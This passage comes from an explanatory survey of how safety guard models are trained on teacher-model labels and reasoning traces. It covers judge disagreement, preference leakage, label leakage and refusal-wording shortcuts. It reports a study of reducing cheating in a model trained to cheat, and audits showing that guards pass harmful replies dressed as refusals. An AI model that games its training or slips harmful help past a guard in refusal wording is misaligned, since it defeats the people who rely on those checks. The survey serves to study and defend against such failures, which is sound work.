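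The researchers built a cleaner training set by keeping only the replies that either no judge or at least five of the seven judges called harmful. This removes contested labels but not errors that all seven judges make. Like the four-in-five rule, it also leaves the student with fewer difficult cases.

A study's conclusion can depend on which models act as judges. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested a safety patch with three judges, which all agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 judgements. For some of the models tested, scoring the same replies with one judge instead of the majority vote reversed whether the patch seemed to help. Judges' reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six models on about 350 prompts and found them generally poor at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better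 at recognising explicit harms such as violence.

According to *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of chatbots, averaging also makes the combined score more lenient when one judge overlooks serious failures. A developer would do better to test each judge on known failures first and exclude any that miss them.

### Preference leakage

Agreement can also arise when a model judges a student model that learned from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after the inflated score that such a student receives. The judge may reward a familiar style or format that the student picked up from its training data, even if the answer is no better.

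To test for this, they gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each one's answers. The same three large models then judged the fine-tuned copies in pairs on two public sets of questions. They started from base models without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's answers.

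Their measure compares how a student does under its own teacher and under the other student's teacher. Let $w_{ii}$ be the percentage of comparisons that student $i$ wins when its own teacher judges, $w_{ij}$ the percentage when teacher $j$ judges, and $a_i$ the average of the two. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - a_i}{a_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - a_j}{a_j}\right).$$

If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

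With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score was 23.6% for students based on Mistral 7B and 27.9% for those based on Qwen 2.5 14B. With Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. With GPT-4o and Llama, they were close to zero. Because the measure only detects differences between judges, this could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students fairly or that they had the same preferences.

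Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini.

| Relation of the data's writer to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Descendant, trained on the judge's answers and given the same prompts again | 19.3% |
| Descendant, given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
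| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The result for descendants is the most awkward for developers, because a team could buy its data from one company and use another company's model as the judge without knowing that the first company's model had learned from the second's. Asking the judge whether it is related to the model that wrote an answer wouldn't help, since the judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time.

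The score also depends on how the student learns from the teacher. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers for preference training. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones. The experiments didn't cover safety, but whether an assistant struck the right balance on the filing cabinet request is subjective. An assistant trained on GPT-4o's refusals and scored by GPT-4o could look safer than it is.

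### Keeping the test set apart

A guard model outputs labels, so a familiar writing style gives it little advantage. But its scores are inflated if the teacher that labelled its training data also labelled the test set. Suppose the teacher labels 90% of the test items correctly. A guard that copies all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, scores 100%, while a guard that labels every item correctly scores 90%.

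Kim and colleagues found the same distortion when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models.

Sharma and colleagues' results show how hard such scores are to interpret. A student trained and tested on GPT-4's labels reached an F1 of 0.575 at identifying distortions, while one trained and tested on the original human labels reached 0.311. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for chance, and they attribute it to GPT-4's labels being more consistent. But consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they are right. When three psychology experts reviewed 101 messages on which the two sets differed, without knowing which labels were GPT-4's, they favored each set almost equally often.

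Da Cruz Filho and colleagues avoided this problem by setting aside five public benchmarks, which already had labels, before Llama Guard 3 labelled anything. These benchmarks contained no harmless prompts, so the team added 600 from other sources. They searched for prompts that appeared in both the training and test data and deleted the training copy. They also included an optional search for near-duplicates.

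The separation wasn't complete, because the team had chosen Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for its results on this same benchmark. Luck usually contributes to the top score among several candidates, so Llama Guard 3's score may be a little too high. The students' scores should be less inflated, since the teacher didn't supply the answers they were scored against.

### What better labels do for a student

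To test whether student models learn less well from faulty labels, Ye and colleagues changed only the labels. They used MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark they had audited, in which models compute medical scores from patients' notes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each score five times, with web search and a calculator but without the original label, and generally kept a result if at least four runs agreed. This produced labels for 887 of the 1,047 test cases and suggested that at least 27% of the original test labels were wrong or impossible to compute.

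Physicians then worked through 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most, one physician per case. Their answers matched 37 of the new labels and 10 of the old ones. The other 13 new labels conflicted with the physician's answer, even though they had held up across repeated runs. The overall error rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose these cases for the disagreement between their labels.

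In the main experiment, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 4,593 cases, rewarding the first for matching the original labels and the second for matching the new ones. Both began at 28% accuracy on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the first averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The second was also 8.7 percentage points ahead on all 887 test cases, but those were scored against the new labels, so some of that lead may come from imitating them. On three related medical tests, the second was ahead by about one point.

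The 13.5-point gap is good evidence that wrong labels can make a student model perform worse, though the size of the gap depends on the choice to test cases where the two sets of labels differed most. The researchers also trained each copy only once. The experiment doesn't show that people have to write the training labels, because the better set also came from a model. The researchers could show which labels were better only because the physicians supplied an independent test.

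A more accurate teacher model still may not produce a better student model. Africa and Mani took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to cheat and fine-tuned it on responses produced by their consistency methods. They then replaced some of those responses with ones from another Llama model, which had either 8 or 70 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in cheating.

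| Share of responses replaced | Replaced with the 8-billion model's | Replaced with the 70-billion model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

The weaker model's responses reduced cheating more, and the stronger model's almost cancelled the benefit. But the two conditions without replacements should have given the same result, so the 5-point gap between them indicates the amount of noise. The paper gives a starting cheating rate of 22.78%, so a fall of 39% must be relative. It also describes the weaker model as instruction-tuned in one place and as a base model in another. Most importantly, the experiment measured how much the student cheated, so it doesn't show that the weaker model's labels were more accurate.

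Africa and Mani suggest that the smaller model's responses may have been closer to what the student would write itself, and so easier to learn from. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026), a study of tracking people's gaze in images, offers some support. Students trained on one teacher's labels reproduced those labels more closely than students trained on human annotations reproduced the annotations. Despite the teacher's errors, the two groups did about equally well when tested against the human annotations.

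But stronger teachers sometimes help a lot. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on material from much larger teachers or from the model itself. The version trained on the larger teachers' material was far more resistant to attacks in all four safety tests than the version trained on its own. A developer choosing between teachers should therefore train a small student on a sample from each and compare the students on independently labelled data.

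### Correcting the count from a small human sample

Such comparisons don't require people to label everything. A small random sample can correct an estimate based on the teacher's labels. Suppose a teacher labels 100,000 prompts and calls 12% of them harmful. People then label 500 of these prompts, chosen at random. They find 20 harmful prompts that the teacher called safe, and 5 safe ones that it called harmful. On balance the teacher missed 15 in 500, or 3%, so the corrected estimate is 15%. In general, with teacher labels $t$ and human labels $h$ coded as 1 for harmful and 0 for safe,

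$$\text{estimate} = \text{average of } t \text{ over all items} + \text{average of } (h - t) \text{ over the human sample}.$$

The uncertainty now comes mostly from how often the teacher and the people disagree. The standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.6 if the developer used only the 500 human labels. Without the teacher, the developer would need about 1,300 human labels to get the same precision. The same method can correct the estimate of a guard's accuracy on a test set that a model has labelled.

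Using a judge model reduces the need for human labels less when the model being tested is as good as the judge. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can then cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This applies to a student model that has become as good as its teacher, so its developers still need a fairly large sample of human labels to measure it.

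Correction also reduces preference leakage. Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that answer than the other one. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced this bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the prompt didn't reduce it, and asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced it only to 15.6.

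The sample that people check has to be random, or the developer has to know how likely each item was to be chosen. Ye and colleagues sent physicians the largest disagreements, which is an efficient way to find and fix bad labels but can't measure the error rate of the whole benchmark. A pipeline such as DT-Guard sends people only conflicts, so its developers would also have to sample the agreed labels to learn how many are wrong. If people checked 300 of those at random and found no errors, the developers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agreed labels were wrong.

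Correcting the average doesn't fix the individual labels. In the example, the developer learns that about 3,000 more prompts are harmful than the teacher reported, but not which ones, so a student trained on the teacher's labels will still learn the teacher's mistakes. But if most of the 20 missed prompts in the sample concern the same subject, the developer can revise the policy on that subject and have the teacher relabel the prompts about it.

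## Whether reasons written with the answer in view teach the judgement

GuardReasoner showed its teacher model the labels before asking it to write the reasoning. If the labels are reliable, this avoids having to discard traces that reach the wrong one, but it also lets the teacher justify a label without making the judgement that the student will have to make.

### How the label gets into a trace

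A label-conditioned teacher draws its trace $r$ from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where $x$ is the item and $y$ its gold label, but the student has to draw from $p(r \mid x)$. Label leakage is the part of the trace that depends on $y$ and can't be worked out from $x$.

Training can't close this gap. The best the student can do is to learn the mixture

$$p_\theta(r \mid x) \approx \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, p(r \mid x, y).$$

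The student guesses a label and then writes the teacher's usual argument for that label. Suppose that four-fifths of the requests that look to the student like the filing cabinet request are labelled "safe". The student will then open about four traces in five with the argument for "safe", and the rest with the argument for "unsafe". If the opening line commits the student to a verdict, the reasoning after it can't improve that verdict.

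The table shows three invented traces for the request, one label-blind and two label-conditioned.

| Part of the trace | Label-blind | Written to justify "safe" | Written to justify "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The user wants to open a locked cabinet and has no key. | This is a harmless request from an owner who is locked out. | This is a request for help in defeating a lock. |
| Evidence | "My" and the lost key suggest ownership, though a thief could write the same. The usual remedies would help a thief little. | The user writes "my filing cabinet" and explains that the key is lost. | The user offers no proof of ownership, and a lost key is a common cover story. |
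| What would change the verdict | A colleague's cabinet, or a wish to leave no marks. | Nothing mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
| Verdict | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

The label-blind trace weighs the evidence against a doubt before reaching a verdict, and it states which facts would reverse that verdict. A student could apply the same steps to a request about a colleague's desk. Both label-conditioned traces reveal the verdict in the first line. They also give opposite interpretations of the lost key, and the student has no basis in the request for choosing between them.

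A developer can also use the label without showing it to the teacher, by discarding label-blind traces that end in the wrong verdict. The traces that survive depend on the label too, but only in a limited way. By Bayes' rule, they follow

$$p_{\text{kept}}(r \mid x) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

Filtering changes the proportions of traces the teacher would have written anyway, but a teacher given the label can write traces it would almost never have written otherwise. An instruction can also reveal the label, as when *ThinkSafe* tells a model to refuse harmful prompts.

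### An older problem with explanations

Researchers encountered label leakage earlier, when they tried to measure the quality of explanations. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) studied explanations in which people had highlighted the words that justified a label. In one dataset, E-SNLI, the task was to say whether a short text supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. A model trained to predict the label from the highlighted words alone was right almost every time. Carton and colleagues thought label leakage was the probable cause, because the annotators had followed different highlighting instructions for each label, so the pattern of highlighting could reveal the answer whatever the words meant.

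Explanations in full sentences can leak the answer more directly, by restating it. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *RORA* that the usual ways of scoring such explanations rewarded this. One older measure, RQ, trains a model with and without the explanations and scores them by the gain in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues tested it on four kinds of explanation for yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

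| Explanation | RQ | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts that people supplied | 0.138 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, followed by "The answer is True" | 0.406 | 0.119 |
| The question and its answer reworded as a statement | 0.376 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.406 | 0.038 |

By the older measure, stating the answer is about three times as good as giving the facts. RORA first fits a small model that predicts the answer from the explanation alone, and marks the words it relies on. A small model can't follow an argument, so those words are probably giveaways. RORA then rewrites them to suit each possible answer and trains an evaluator to ignore whatever changes. The score is the average of

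$$\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x),$$

which is how much the rest of the explanation raises the probability of the correct answer. With the giveaways neutralised, the facts score well whether or not the answer follows them, and the restatements score close to zero. RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges did.

A developer who checks traces by asking another model to infer the verdict from them runs into the same problem, because a trace that opens with "This request is harmful" passes easily. Jiang and colleagues were scoring explanations, though, and did not test whether explanations that leak the answer make worse training data.

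### The same maths problems, with and without the answer

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of the training question in mathematics. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning for the same set of problems under two conditions. The prompt in the blind condition contained only the problem, while the prompt in the conditioned one also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

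The model attempted each problem twice in each condition, and the researchers kept the first attempt that ended in the correct answer. They then narrowed the set to the 935 problems with a correct trace in both conditions and fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on each condition's traces.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. For the programming test, the researchers repeated the procedure with 379 coding problems, showing the teacher a reference solution instead of an answer.

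| Test | Blind traces | Conditioned traces | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, two hardest levels | 92.6 | 72.5 | 20.1 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-style problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, general knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
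| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice, science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. Training on the blind traces did not hurt its performance, but training on the conditioned traces made it much worse. The penalty from conditioned traces generally grew with difficulty. On the two multiple-choice tests, the differences were within the noise.

A weaker starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, improved with both kinds of traces, but less with conditioned ones. Its MATH-500 score rose from 79.6% to 89.7% after training on blind traces and to 82.4% after training on conditioned ones. A team that had tried only conditioned traces would have seen an improvement and had no reason to suspect that blind traces would have raised the score about seven points more.

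Conditioned traces also lowered the scores of students that hadn't written them. A Qwen3-8B student lost 14.8 points with traces from one other model family and 10.2 with traces from another. A much smaller student lost 6.9 points on average, but its losses in three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so the average isn't very reliable.

### What did the damage

Lee and colleagues suspected that a teacher that sees the answer reasons backwards from it. As a sign of this, they measured how often a trace states the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. This happened in 26.6% of traces written without seeing the answer and 47.4% of those written with it. The difference carried over to the students, although neither saw an answer when tested. The student trained on the first kind of trace stated its own final answer that early in 36.5% of its solutions, and the student trained on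 the second kind did so in 48.7%.

The conditioned traces were also shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters against 24,700 for the blind traces, so seeing less reasoning might have hurt the students trained on them. The researchers cut each blind trace to the length of the matching conditioned trace, keeping the correct answer, and trained another student. It scored 95.0%, almost the same as with the full traces, which rules out length as the cause. When tested, the student trained on conditioned traces wrote longer solutions than the blind student and failed to produce a usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%.

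Next they split the conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. The early group's student scored 64.2% and the late group's 86.2%. The two groups covered different problems, so the researchers also trained students on the blind traces for the same problems, which scored 94.0% and 94.8%. Subtracting that difference leaves the part of the gap that the problems themselves can't explain:

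$$(86.2 - 64.2) - (94.8 - 94.0) = 21.2 \text{ points}.$$

The average over three runs was 16.9. Deleting the line that first stated the answer from each early trace, about 1.4% of the text, raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%. Filtering out early answers would therefore recover much of the loss, but the late group still scored 8.6 points below its blind counterpart.

The most useful result for anyone writing a teacher's prompt comes from Lee and colleagues, who varied the instruction while leaving the answer visible. Asking the teacher to reason towards the answer lowered the score by 16.2 points. Asking it to derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end lowered the score by 4.3. Two neutral instructions, called "final-check" and "out-of-band", lowered it by 1.3 and 0.7. The researchers trained the neutral versions with a slightly different technique that may have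 added about a point to their scores, so the true drops could be nearer two. Even so, most of the harm came from asking the teacher to justify a known answer, and little from showing it the answer.

The effect of a visible answer varies between teachers. Across eight models that each learned from their own traces, the penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points and had a correlation of 0.96 with the rise in the answer-first rate. A developer could measure that rise on a small sample before generating a full set of traces. However, the evidence comes from only eight models, and the researchers dropped a ninth because both versions of it broke down in training.

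### Whether a safety verdict needs a derivation

Lee and colleagues used no safety data, and their results could point either way for a guard model. The penalty disappeared on multiple-choice tests, where the student model chooses from four options, much as a guard chooses from two or three labels. A model can't guess the answer to an olympiad problem, so a habit of starting with the answer badly hurts its performance, but it can often guess "safe" correctly from the request alone, and then a justification written afterwards does little harm. Guards also perform almost as well without written reasoning, as the latent-step guards showed. If the student hardly uses the reasoning steps, it may not matter much whether the teacher saw the answer before writing them.

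However, the multiple-choice result is narrower than it seems. The students in those tests had trained on the mathematics traces, so the result means that damage from those traces didn't spread to questions of another kind. Lee and colleagues did not test the counterpart of GuardReasoner's method, which would be to show a teacher the correct option, collect its justifications and train a student on them. Both students also scored low for a model of this type, so they may have had little chance to reason in these tests.

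The difficulty of the request also matters. A request for a bomb recipe resembles the easiest level of MATH-500, where conditioning on the answer caused no loss. The cabinet request is harder because a guard has to weigh ownership, the usefulness of the advice to a thief and the harm of refusing, and any of these can decide the verdict. If the mathematics results carry over, they should carry over to requests like this one. Averaging over a benchmark full of obvious cases would mostly hide the loss on them. The multiple-choice comparison is probably a fair guide to most requests a guard sees, but a poor one to the borderline requests that developers wanted traces for.

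### What the safety experiments add

The closest experiment on safety data comes from NVIDIA. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as the teacher. They gave it the conversation, a list of harm categories and the gold labels, and asked it to work out why the labels applied without mentioning them. When they read 100 of the traces, they found that it often mentioned the labels anyway, so they used pattern matching and a judge model to filter and regenerate the data.

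That filter removes explicit references to the labels, but it might not catch a trace that starts from the verdict. A request to explain why a label applies also resembles the instruction that did the most damage in mathematics.

Sreedhar and colleagues trained student models on these traces, on one-sentence summaries of them, and on labels alone. The table gives the models' average F1 on standard safety benchmarks and on policies they hadn't seen in training, such as rules for a game or a film studio.

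| Training | Llama 8B, standard | Llama 8B, new policies | Gemma 4B, standard | Gemma 4B, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| Full traces, about 300 tokens | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.834 |
| One-sentence traces, about 15 tokens | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.840 |

Label-conditioned traces helped both students, with no collapse like the one on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues likewise report that their smallest GuardReasoner gained 6.3 points over label-only training. These gains don't rule out leakage, because the weaker mathematics model also improved on conditioned traces, but by less than half the gain it would have made on label-blind ones. The NVIDIA results don't include a student trained on label-blind traces from the same teacher, so they can't show whether the same thing happened there.

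Comparing one-sentence traces with full ones helps show how much reasoning a guard needs. Students trained on one-sentence traces, which have room for a verdict and one reason but no weighing, did as well on the standard benchmarks as students trained on full traces. On new policies, the Llama student did better with full traces, which fits the idea that unfamiliar rules require deliberation. The support for that idea is weak, because the Gemma student's overall average was slightly higher with one-sentence traces.

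Label-blind traces don't guarantee a good guard either. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, criticise the practice of giving a teacher the gold label to justify. To build their own guard, ARBITER, they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write label-blind traces, then trained the same model on them. They compared traces that argue both verdicts with ordinary one-sided ones, and standard fine-tuning with the weighted loss that keeps long reasoning from outweighing the label. Averaging their F1 scores over three training sets and three test sets gives these results:

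| Traces | Standard loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | Not tested |
| One-sided | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Two-sided | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the standard loss, one-sided label-blind traces made the guard worse on all nine combinations of training and test data. The weighted loss fixed this. However, there is no result for a guard trained on labels with the weighted loss, which might have matched the other two guards. Removing the label from the teacher's prompt therefore won't help much if the teacher reasons poorly or if the loss trains the student mostly to copy prose.

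ARBITER also scored 0.8 to 1.5 points higher than the NVIDIA guards in three of four comparisons on shared datasets, and about two points lower in the fourth. The guards differ in teacher, loss and form of reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of conditioning on the label. A direct test would give one teacher the same safety items with and without the labels, train identical students on the two sets of outputs, and score borderline requests separately.

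### Keeping the label out

The simplest remedy is to have the teacher reason from the item alone, and to use the gold label only afterwards to discard traces that reach the wrong verdict. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, built data this way for a guard that checks a reply while an assistant is still writing it. Such a guard has to judge an unfinished reply, so the researchers cut real replies short at random points and gave GPT-4o only the beginning. GPT-4o predicted the rest in outline and then reasoned about whether the reply was safe.

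A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each prediction with the real continuation. The researchers dropped poor matches and any reasoning that conflicted with the gold label. The teacher, GPT-4o, had the same information the student would have. If it had read the whole reply, it could have "predicted" turns that nobody could foresee, and the student would have learned to invent them.

If a pipeline has to show the teacher the label, a developer can change the instruction. For the cabinet request, the prompt might tell the teacher to examine the request as if it had no label, consider what would count against each verdict, and give its own verdict only at the end. In mathematics, the equivalent instruction removed 11.9 of the 16.2 points of damage. This approach also keeps every item, including those the teacher would have judged wrongly without the label. But if the gold label is wrong,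 it can still steer the teacher's reasoning towards the wrong verdict.

### Arguing for both verdicts

If a teacher model has to argue for both "safe" and "unsafe", its choice of side can't reveal the label. ARBITER's teacher writes its harmless and harmful readings separately, so neither can influence the other, and receives them in random order when it compares them. For the cabinet request, the teacher would have to describe in the harmful reading what a thief could do with the answer, then explain in the comparison why that isn't enough to make the request unsafe.

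Training uses the gold label again. After the comparison, the target text names the winning side, which is taken from the gold label. If the teacher's comparison favoured the wrong side, the student can be trained on an argument for one verdict followed by the opposite verdict. An extra term in the loss reduces this conflict by pushing the student's internal representation of the comparison towards the side that matches the gold label, but this means the method is label-blind only while the teacher is writing.

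Because a teacher model tends to justify any label it is given, Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested GPT-4o-mini by asking it both why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. One of the two questions always contradicted the gold label. They discarded the model's explanation if it accepted the false premise or rejected the true one. If both answers agreed with the gold label, they kept the words that the model cited in both.

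Given a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, GPT-4o-mini rejected the suggestion that the request was safe, and both of its answers cited the hacking and the theft. For the cabinet request, it would have to reject the premise when asked why the request was unsafe. If a teacher answered with a fluent account of burglary instead, that would show that its explanations depend more on the question than on the request.

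One expert marked the unsafe words in 150 prompts and agreed moderately with the surviving explanations (kappa 0.44 to 0.55). Most disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended, such as "kill" versus "kill someone". The method produces lists of words, so its results aren't evidence that longer traces filtered this way would teach a student to weigh evidence. A developer could still ask a teacher the same two questions before trusting it to write traces.

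### What filtering throws away

Each of these filters removes the items the teacher gets wrong, so it tends to remove a larger share of the hard items than of the easy ones. Suppose a dataset has 900 easy requests and 100 hard ones, and the teacher judges 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly. The filter keeps 855 easy traces and 60 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 10% to about 6.6%.

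More attempts recover some of the losses. If the teacher's errors were independent, four attempts would yield at least one correct trace for about 97 of the 100 hard requests. But a teacher tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real number would be lower. Some of the recovered traces would also contain poor reasoning that reached the right answer by luck.

Islam and Surdeanu's double-question filter kept explanations for 65.7% and 66.7% of the prompts in two safety datasets and 85.8% in a third. To see whether the gaps mattered, they discarded more explanations at random. With only 40% of prompts explained, the guard identified unsafe words almost as well as with the full set. A guard can therefore learn from fewer explanations, but the experiment didn't test whether losing the hard ones is harmful, because every explanation in it had already passed the filter.

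One way to fill the gaps is to show the teacher the answer only where it failed, as the STaR method does. Lee and colleagues tried this on MATH-500. A student trained only on traces in which Qwen3-8B had solved the problem without seeing the answer scored 95.2%. When they added answer-guided traces for the problems Qwen3-8B had failed, which made up 45.8% of the combined data, the score fell to 91.2%. With a weaker model, the score fell by 1.5 points. In mathematics, leaving out the problems the teacher failed worked better than adding answer-guided traces for them.

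Safety developers have a middle course, because a guard can learn from a label without a trace. Islam and Surdeanu keep every prompt and train on the label alone where they have no explanation. In LR-Guard, the guard that replaces written reasoning with 32 special tokens, Islam and colleagues keep part of the reasoning as well. LR-Guard learns to match ARBITER's internal representations of the safe reading, the unsafe reading and the comparison:

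$$L_{\text{align}} = w_s d_s + w_u d_u + w_c d_c,$$

where each $d$ measures the mismatch on one of these parts. If ARBITER's verdict agrees with the gold label, all three weights are 1. If it disagrees, the weights on the two readings fall to 0.25 and the weight on the comparison falls to 0. The student also stops copying ARBITER's verdict and learns that from the gold label.

This makes sense for a request like the cabinet one, since a teacher can describe both the locked-out owner and the thief accurately and still choose wrongly between them. LR-Guard scored higher than ARBITER on six of nine combinations of training and test data, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the change in weights from the rest of the design. On the items where the teacher erred, the student gets two readings and a verdict but no example of how to weigh the readings against each other.

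## Whether students learn harm or the wording that goes with it

A student model can give the right verdict on every training example and still have learned the wrong rule. If most training requests that mention a lock come from burglars, a model that flags every mention of locks will score well on that data, but it will also flag someone who has lost the key to a filing cabinet. The word "lock" is a surface cue, meaning that it goes with the label in the data but doesn't make the label true. Synthetic data is prone to such cues because models write in habitual ways and developers often use different models or instructions to generate the safe and the harmful examples.

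### How the cues get in

To teach a guard model to judge replies, a developer needs both safe and harmful replies to harmful prompts. A cautious assistant will supply the safe ones, usually as polite refusals, but rarely the harmful ones. Developers get the harmful replies from models with little safety training instead, so a reply's tone predicts its label. Even a small classifier can detect such differences in style, as in the preference leakage experiments.

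NVIDIA's Aegis2.0 dataset has this split between generators. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) used Mistral 7B, an early open model, to write most of the responses, and it complied with many harmful requests. That left too few refusals, so they had the more cautious Gemma 2 27B write another 5,200 responses that declined to engage.

Rao and colleagues built WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, more carefully. They sent each synthetic prompt to eight models, some of them tuned to be uncensored, with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 labelled the responses, and the team re-sorted any that didn't match the instruction. They also added compliant responses full of caveats and warnings, because an early classifier had misjudged responses like these. The dataset was balanced between harmful and harmless prompts, and between refusals and compliance, but refusal was not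 balanced against the harmfulness of the response.

Requests have cues too. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, scored how strongly each word $w$ in WildGuard's training prompts went with each label $y$:

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

A word scores high if it is common and appears much more often with one label than with the other. The strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "what", "how" and "can". Safe prompts in this data tend to be questions, and harmful ones tend to be commands.

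### Why tone can be enough

In August 2026, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, published an audit of two guard training sets. These are their counts for WildGuardMix's responses to harmful prompts:

| Response | Labelled unharmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10,651 | 0 |
| Complies | 2,294 | 8,341 |

A student that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would be right on 18,992 of the 21,286 responses, or 89%. A student that knew only the overall share of harmful responses would have an average loss of 0.67. Knowing whether each response refuses would cut that to 0.26, all of it from compliant responses. The student can bring its loss on refusals to zero from tone alone, so training gives it no reason to check what else a refusal contains.

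GuardReasoner's training set, which draws heavily on WildGuardMix, is nearly as lopsided. Only 114 of its 19,750 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled harmful, and a classifier that used only tone would correctly label 93% of the responses to such prompts.

The rule is usually sound, because a real refusal does no harm. It fails when a response contains refusal wording but still gives harmful help, and the training data has almost no labelled examples of such responses.

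Some examples may have been mislabelled. When Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with people's on 500 items, the two sets matched on 95% of the refusal labels and 92% of the prompt labels, but on only 82% of the labels for harmful responses. Tone can also sway models that judge safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models from 2023 and 2024 to compare responses with copies that differed only by an added apology. Neither version was safer, but nine of the models clearly favoured the apologetic one, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. The effect was much smaller when the responses differed in more than the apology. Still, a teacher with this bias could label a harmful response as unharmful because it sounds like a refusal, which would put the cue in the gold labels as well as the text. Having people relabel a sample of the 10,651 refusals would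 show how often that happened.

### What the guards learned

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards to see whether they relied on the cue. Guards trained on the two audited datasets sometimes treated refusal wording as a sign of safety and passed harmful responses that they caught without it. Neutral wording had far less effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the errors. Smaller models were generally more affected than larger ones from the same family.

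Two guards trained on Aegis2.0 or data derived from it made this mistake much less often. The responses Gemma added include plain refusals, offers of other help, explanations of the possible harm and attempts to move to a safer subject. A student trained on many kinds of safe response should be less likely to rely on refusal wording when judging whether a response is safe.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing finished guards, which differ in their starting models and labels as well as in the variety of their safe responses. Some guards whose makers haven't disclosed their training data also had the weakness, and outsiders can't check whether that data was similarly lopsided. A proper test would be to train the same guard twice, with and without the varied responses.

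Feng and colleagues also built a repair that doesn't require retraining. It finds the internal components of a trained guard that contribute most to the mistake and switches them off. In seven guards, this removed most of the effect. Average F1 on unaltered responses fell by 0.3 points on one test set and rose by 2.5 on another. The guards also recognised real refusals almost as well as before, so that ability seems partly separate from the tendency to equate refusal with safety. The repair needs examples of the failure, so it can't correct for a cue that nobody has noticed.

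### A plausible trace can rest on the wrong feature

GuardReasoner still had the weakness despite its training on written reasoning, though less severely than WildGuard. After the repair, more of the weakness remained in the two GuardReasoner models than in the other five guards.

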